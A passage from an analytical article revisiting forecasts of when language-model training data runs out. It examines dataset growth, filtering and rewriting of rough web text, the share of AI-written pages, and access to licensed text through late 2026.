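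The formula also gives the date that the revision left out. If developers could use all 3,100 trillion tokens on the web, with no filtering and no repetition, datasets growing at the 2024 rate would reach that size around 2031. Allowing for repeated passes would add a year or two. This is the nearest 2024 equivalent of the old low-quality forecast, and it falls at the start of that forecast's range of 2030 to 2050, even though the estimate of the stock had more than tripled.

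### Separating the causes

Between the low-quality forecast of 2022 and the forecast of 2024, the researchers raised their projection of demand and replaced the broad stock with a smaller one. Combining each stock with each demand trend separates the effects of these two changes on the date. The 2022 stock of 740 trillion words is about 930 trillion tokens.

| Stock | 2022 demand trend | 2024 demand trend |
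|---|---|---|
| 2022 low-quality stock, 930 trillion tokens | 2036 | 2030 |
| 2024 effective stock, 300 trillion tokens | 2033 | 2028 |

Changing only the demand trend moves the date about six years earlier for the larger stock and five for the smaller one. Changing only the stock moves it two or three years earlier. Faster demand therefore accounts for most of the shift, whichever change is applied first. This conclusion depends on starting from the hand-calculated date of 2036. Demand would explain only about half of the move to 2028 if the starting point were the published trend median of 2032.4, and more than four fifths if it were the compute median of 2040.5.

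The rise in demand has two parts, a higher starting point and faster growth afterwards. The 2022 trend implied that the largest datasets would hold about 5 trillion tokens at the start of 2024, but they held about twice that. This difference alone moves the date for the larger stock from 2036 to 2034, and the faster growth moves it to 2030. There was already a slight sign of this acceleration in the data behind the first forecast. In *Trends in training dataset sizes*, Villalobos and Ho noted that language datasets seemed to have grown faster since 2014 than before, but they had too few models to be confident and fitted a single trend to the whole period since 1990.

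## Have the assumptions held up by late 2026?

Epoch AI's forecasts assume that training datasets keep growing, that models can learn from fairly rough text, that people write the text, and that developers can get hold of it.

### Dataset growth

The 2024 forecast started from about 10 trillion training tokens and multiplied that by 2.4 every year, which gives 30 trillion for April 2025. That month, Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen3, which Epoch AI lists at 30 trillion and 36 trillion tokens respectively. The forecast was about right up to that point, although some of Llama 4's tokens may not be text because it also trained on images.

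Epoch AI's later figure for the growth of language datasets is 3.7 times a year, much higher than 2.4. Starting from Qwen3, datasets growing at the higher rate would reach about 290 trillion tokens by December 2026, almost the whole effective stock of 300 trillion. At 2.4 times a year, they would reach about 150 trillion. The slower rate fits the largest datasets better. Epoch AI's table lists Llama 3 at 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, and Qwen3 was 2.4 times as large a year later. The table also lists GPT-4 at 4.9 trillion in March 2023, which implies growth of 2.6 times a year from GPT-4 to Qwen3. Because the table goes back to 2010 and includes many small research models, 3.7 is better read as a trend for language models in general, while the exhaustion date depends only on the largest ones.

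The table's entry for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is far above the trend at 150 trillion tokens. The table lists only 23 trillion for the smaller model released the same day and gives no explanation for the larger figure. If someone estimated it from the computing power used in training, it counts tokens again on every pass over the data and is a poor guide to the number of distinct tokens.

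It is hard to tell whether datasets stayed on trend in 2026, because the companies most likely to have the largest ones no longer publish their size. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). On the 2024 trend, the largest dataset would now hold about 130 trillion tokens. That exceeds the roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens of usable text in Epoch AI's central estimate, so a developer on this path would have to repeat text, generate some, or filter less strictly.

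Two 2026 papers give indirect signs of heavy demand for training data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) uses a ratio of 600 training tokens per parameter, taken from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 and 30 times the compute-optimal ratio. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) estimates that frontier models are overtrained by up to a factor of 100. Epoch AI had projected that overtraining on that scale would exhaust the supply of text in 2025.

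In November 2026, OpenAI released another kind of evidence, the loss of its base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

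A developer that had run out of useful text and could only enlarge its models should see its loss level off. OpenAI's loss did look rather flat for a while, but whatever held its models back did not do so permanently. The commentary in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and a sharp improvement beginning with GPT-5.3.

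The curve does not show whether data caused the loss to fall. More text would lower the loss, but so would larger models, better filtering, synthetic data or a better training method. Pachocki describes the training material as "a very large corpus of data", which is consistent with any of these. OpenAI also measured the loss on a small sample of its own code, so the results are weak evidence of how well the models predict a forum thread. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, which Don't Worry About the Vase considers possible but doubtful. In December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) added Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time.

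### The value of rough text

Epoch AI assumed in 2024 that 10 to 40 percent of web text is worth keeping. Filters in use can be much stricter. In experiments by Mohri and colleagues, the standard RefinedWeb filter keeps 13 percent of raw web text and the stricter DCLM-Baseline filter about 2 percent. Some of the loss comes from selecting only English pages, which by itself removes more than 70 percent. Still, keeping 2 percent of the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens would leave about 10 trillion. By the crossing formula, training would use up that amount almost five years sooner than the full 510 trillion.

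The most widely cited evidence against rough text is *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025), which continued the training of four finished models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on Twitter posts. The junk set contained posts shorter than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. The control set contained posts longer than 100 tokens with none. Each set had about 1.2 million tokens. In another version of the experiment, a language model sorted the posts by content, marking clickbait, conspiracy theories and exaggerated claims as junk.

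The table shows Llama 3 8B's scores, out of 100, on school science questions answered with step-by-step reasoning and on a test of finding and combining information in long texts.

| Further training on | Science questions | Long texts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 |
| Long, ignored posts | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| Junk by content | 67.7 | 86.2 |
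| 80% junk by content, 20% better posts | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| Better posts by content | 76.6 | 93.8 |

The damage from short, popular posts was large, and further training on clean text repaired only part of it. The models' most common failure was skipping steps in their reasoning, perhaps because the posts were under 30 tokens long. But when a fifth of the training posts were better ones, nearly all the damage from posts classed as junk for their content disappeared. Every post in the experiment, including the long, unpopular ones, belongs to the stock that the 2022 paper called low-quality. The results therefore show that this stock varies a great deal in quality, which is a reason to sort it. They are weaker evidence about training a model from scratch, where such posts would be mixed with trillions of tokens of other text, not saved for the end of training.

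Mohri and colleagues did train their models from scratch. They drew 670 million tokens at random from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions, and trained models of different sizes for many passes on the unfiltered text and on each filtered version. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filtered versions than with the unfiltered text, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best with the unfiltered text. The researchers measured loss on three cleaner collections, including one of educational text, so the test did not favor rough writing.

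They then added pages whose words they had shuffled. Given enough training, these pages also improved the 330-million-parameter model in most of the mixtures. Their explanation is that a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains "France" and "Paris", and a large enough model can learn from that without learning the shuffled word order.

Unfiltered text outperforms filtered text only when training uses a lot of computing power. With a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text needed about one pass to overtake RefinedWeb when the pool held 670 million tokens, three passes at 2 billion and ten at 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. Mohri and colleagues extended these trends to a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens and put the crossover near 10<sup>30</sup> operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for today's largest training runs and ten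 times a forecast they cite for 2030. If computing power kept growing at the pace of that forecast, the largest runs would reach the crossover around 2032, at the far end of the 2024 range for exhaustion. The extrapolation covers a 24,000-fold increase in the amount of text, so the date could easily be off by years. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important until the crossover.

This also explains why filtering gave better results in other experiments. *TBDFiltering* (2026) compared Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion tokens of filtered web text with models trained on a random sample of the same size, and the filtered text gave clearly better results on eight tasks. A developer who can use only a fraction of the available text should take the best of it. When text is scarce, a strict filter means training on the same pages repeatedly. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026)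 tested this case and found that training once on all the unfiltered text beat repeating a strictly filtered part, though a moderate filter with some repetition would probably beat both.

The same experiments cast doubt on Epoch AI's assumption about how much repeating text helps. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, overfitted to repeated text sooner than ordinary models. If developers rely on such models, training on the same text several times may increase the effective amount of data by less than the factor of two to five in the 2024 estimate.

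Patel and Han trained small models using combinations of training methods and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computing power needed by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. They suspect that careful selection helps large models less, since these have capacity to spare and may benefit from text that is "mostly garbage". Goyal and colleagues had already argued in 2024, from experiments with models of images and text, that filters should loosen as computing power grows.

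The AI Index takes the opposite view, that improving datasets now matters more than enlarging them. Its main example is Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters that scores about as well as the far larger Grok 4 on several benchmarks, including a mathematics competition. The comparison is a poor test of web filtering because such scores also depend on the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text.

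A developer can also have a model rewrite a rough page, rather than use it as it is or throw it away. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) started with pages that had passed basic rule-based filters. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model work out each page's purpose and write an improved version. They then kept the best tenth of the rewrites and mixed them with the best tenth of the original pages. The table gives average scores on 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect result.

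| Model size | Best original pages | Originals plus rewrites | Best pages from twice as large a pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 28.9 | 29.9 | 29.4 |
| 3 billion | 36.2 | 37.5 | 36.9 |
| 7 billion | 42.0 | 44.5 | 42.5 |

Rewriting web pages improved results more than doubling the supply of pages did, and about 82 percent of the rewritten text came from pages that the usual filter would have discarded. But the rewriting model is ten times larger than the largest model trained in the experiment, and some of the gain may come from what it learned in its own training. Models trained on rewritten text alone did worse than models trained on the best original pages. The rewriting also didn't cover the roughest material, which the basic filters had already removed.

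### AI-written text

The estimates of the stock assume that people write the text. Two large studies in 2026 measured how far this is still true of the web. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on 490,000 English-language pages, 10,000 from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10 percent of pages showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Among pages with a publication date after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the share was 35 percent. In the first half of 2026, the share was about 9 percent on .com sites and about 1 percent on .edu and .gov sites.

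The 35 percent figure is less certain than the 10 percent one. According to Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10 to 15 percent of pages have a machine-readable date, and these are not a random selection. The July figure therefore comes from at most 1,500 pages. News sites and company blogs probably date their pages more reliably than hobbyists do, and may also use AI more.

The detector also makes mistakes. It flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, when there was hardly any AI text. It agreed with a more accurate commercial version on 96 percent of pages, but most pages are clearly written by people, so two detectors can agree that often and still disagree about many of the doubtful ones. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61.

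Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, also arrived at 35 percent, using the Internet Archive. They sampled sites by the month the archive first saved them, from August 2022 to May 2025, and tested the longest paragraph of each page. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because their figure describes new sites in mid-2025, while Pew's covers everything dated since late 2022 and still online in July 2026. Both studies also used Pangram's detectors, so they may share the same errors.

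Neither study reveals much about most of the text in the broad stock. Common Crawl has few pages from sites that require a login, and Dolezal and colleagues left out paragraphs under 100 words, which excludes nearly all posts and messages. They also note that detecting AI writing in very short texts can be impossible.

AI writing breaks the link between the number of internet users and the amount of text. Suppose the user-based method predicts that people will add 7 percent to the stock each year, but AI writes 35 percent of new text. If the AI text comes on top of the predicted human text, the stock grows by almost 11 percent a year. If it replaces some of that human text, people add only about 4.5 percent. The assumption of constant output per user could then fail even if everyone online published as much as before, because they would write less of it themselves.

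However, this has little effect on the exhaustion date. Epoch AI's main forecast relies on a count of web pages that includes AI-written ones, but removing a tenth of the text would bring exhaustion forward by less than two months. By the user-based formula, about 70 percent of everything people had written online by 2026 also dates from before ChatGPT.

The effect of AI text on models trained on it may matter more. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages were more alike in meaning than human-written ones, with an average similarity score a third higher. They warn that this makes model collapse, the gradual degradation of models trained on the output of earlier models, a practical concern. The AI Index reports that developers can avoid collapse by keeping real data in the training data.

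The AI Index concludes that there is still no definitive evidence that deliberately generated text can fully make up for a shortage of real data when a model first learns to predict text. Mixing generated and real text can speed up training by a factor of five to ten, but in the research it reviews, the final models were no better than those trained on real data. Training on generated text alone has worked mainly for small models and narrow tasks. The rewriting experiments are somewhat more encouraging because the mixture beat a larger supply of real pages, but only in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

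### Access to the text

Developers other than large companies can now gather the 10<sup>14</sup> (100 trillion) words that the 2022 paper associated with a large company. The Common Crawl archive is public, and a collection from it that ends before 2023 contains 240 trillion tokens, or about 190 trillion words.

Reaching 10<sup>15</sup> words, the 2022 figure for all large technology companies together, would require the text on social platforms and in messages, but the deals in the AI Index cover other material. The New York Times licensed its content to Amazon in May 2025, and Meta was reportedly in talks with news organisations by mid-2025. Health companies such as Bristol Myers Squibb have also turned to proprietary data. Such text may be accurate and well edited, but there is not much of it. A newspaper that printed 200 articles of 1,000 words every day for a century would have published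 about 7 billion words, and some 14,000 such archives would be needed to reach 10<sup>14</sup> words.

Nguyen and colleagues mention licensing text from Reddit and news sites as a way around the shortage. They add that filtered web crawls can still contribute more tokens and improve model performance more, even though the average web page is worse. A developer without its own social platform may therefore delay running out of text for longer by making better use of the web pages it already has than by buying access to user-written text.

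The supply of openly available pages is shrinking, according to the AI Index. Blocking crawlers keeps them from collecting a website's future pages, but it does not delete the copies that archives and developers already hold. Even if blocking stopped the stock from growing, the exhaustion date would hardly move. A court ruling that put half of the collected text off limits would have a larger effect, bringing the date forward by about ten months.
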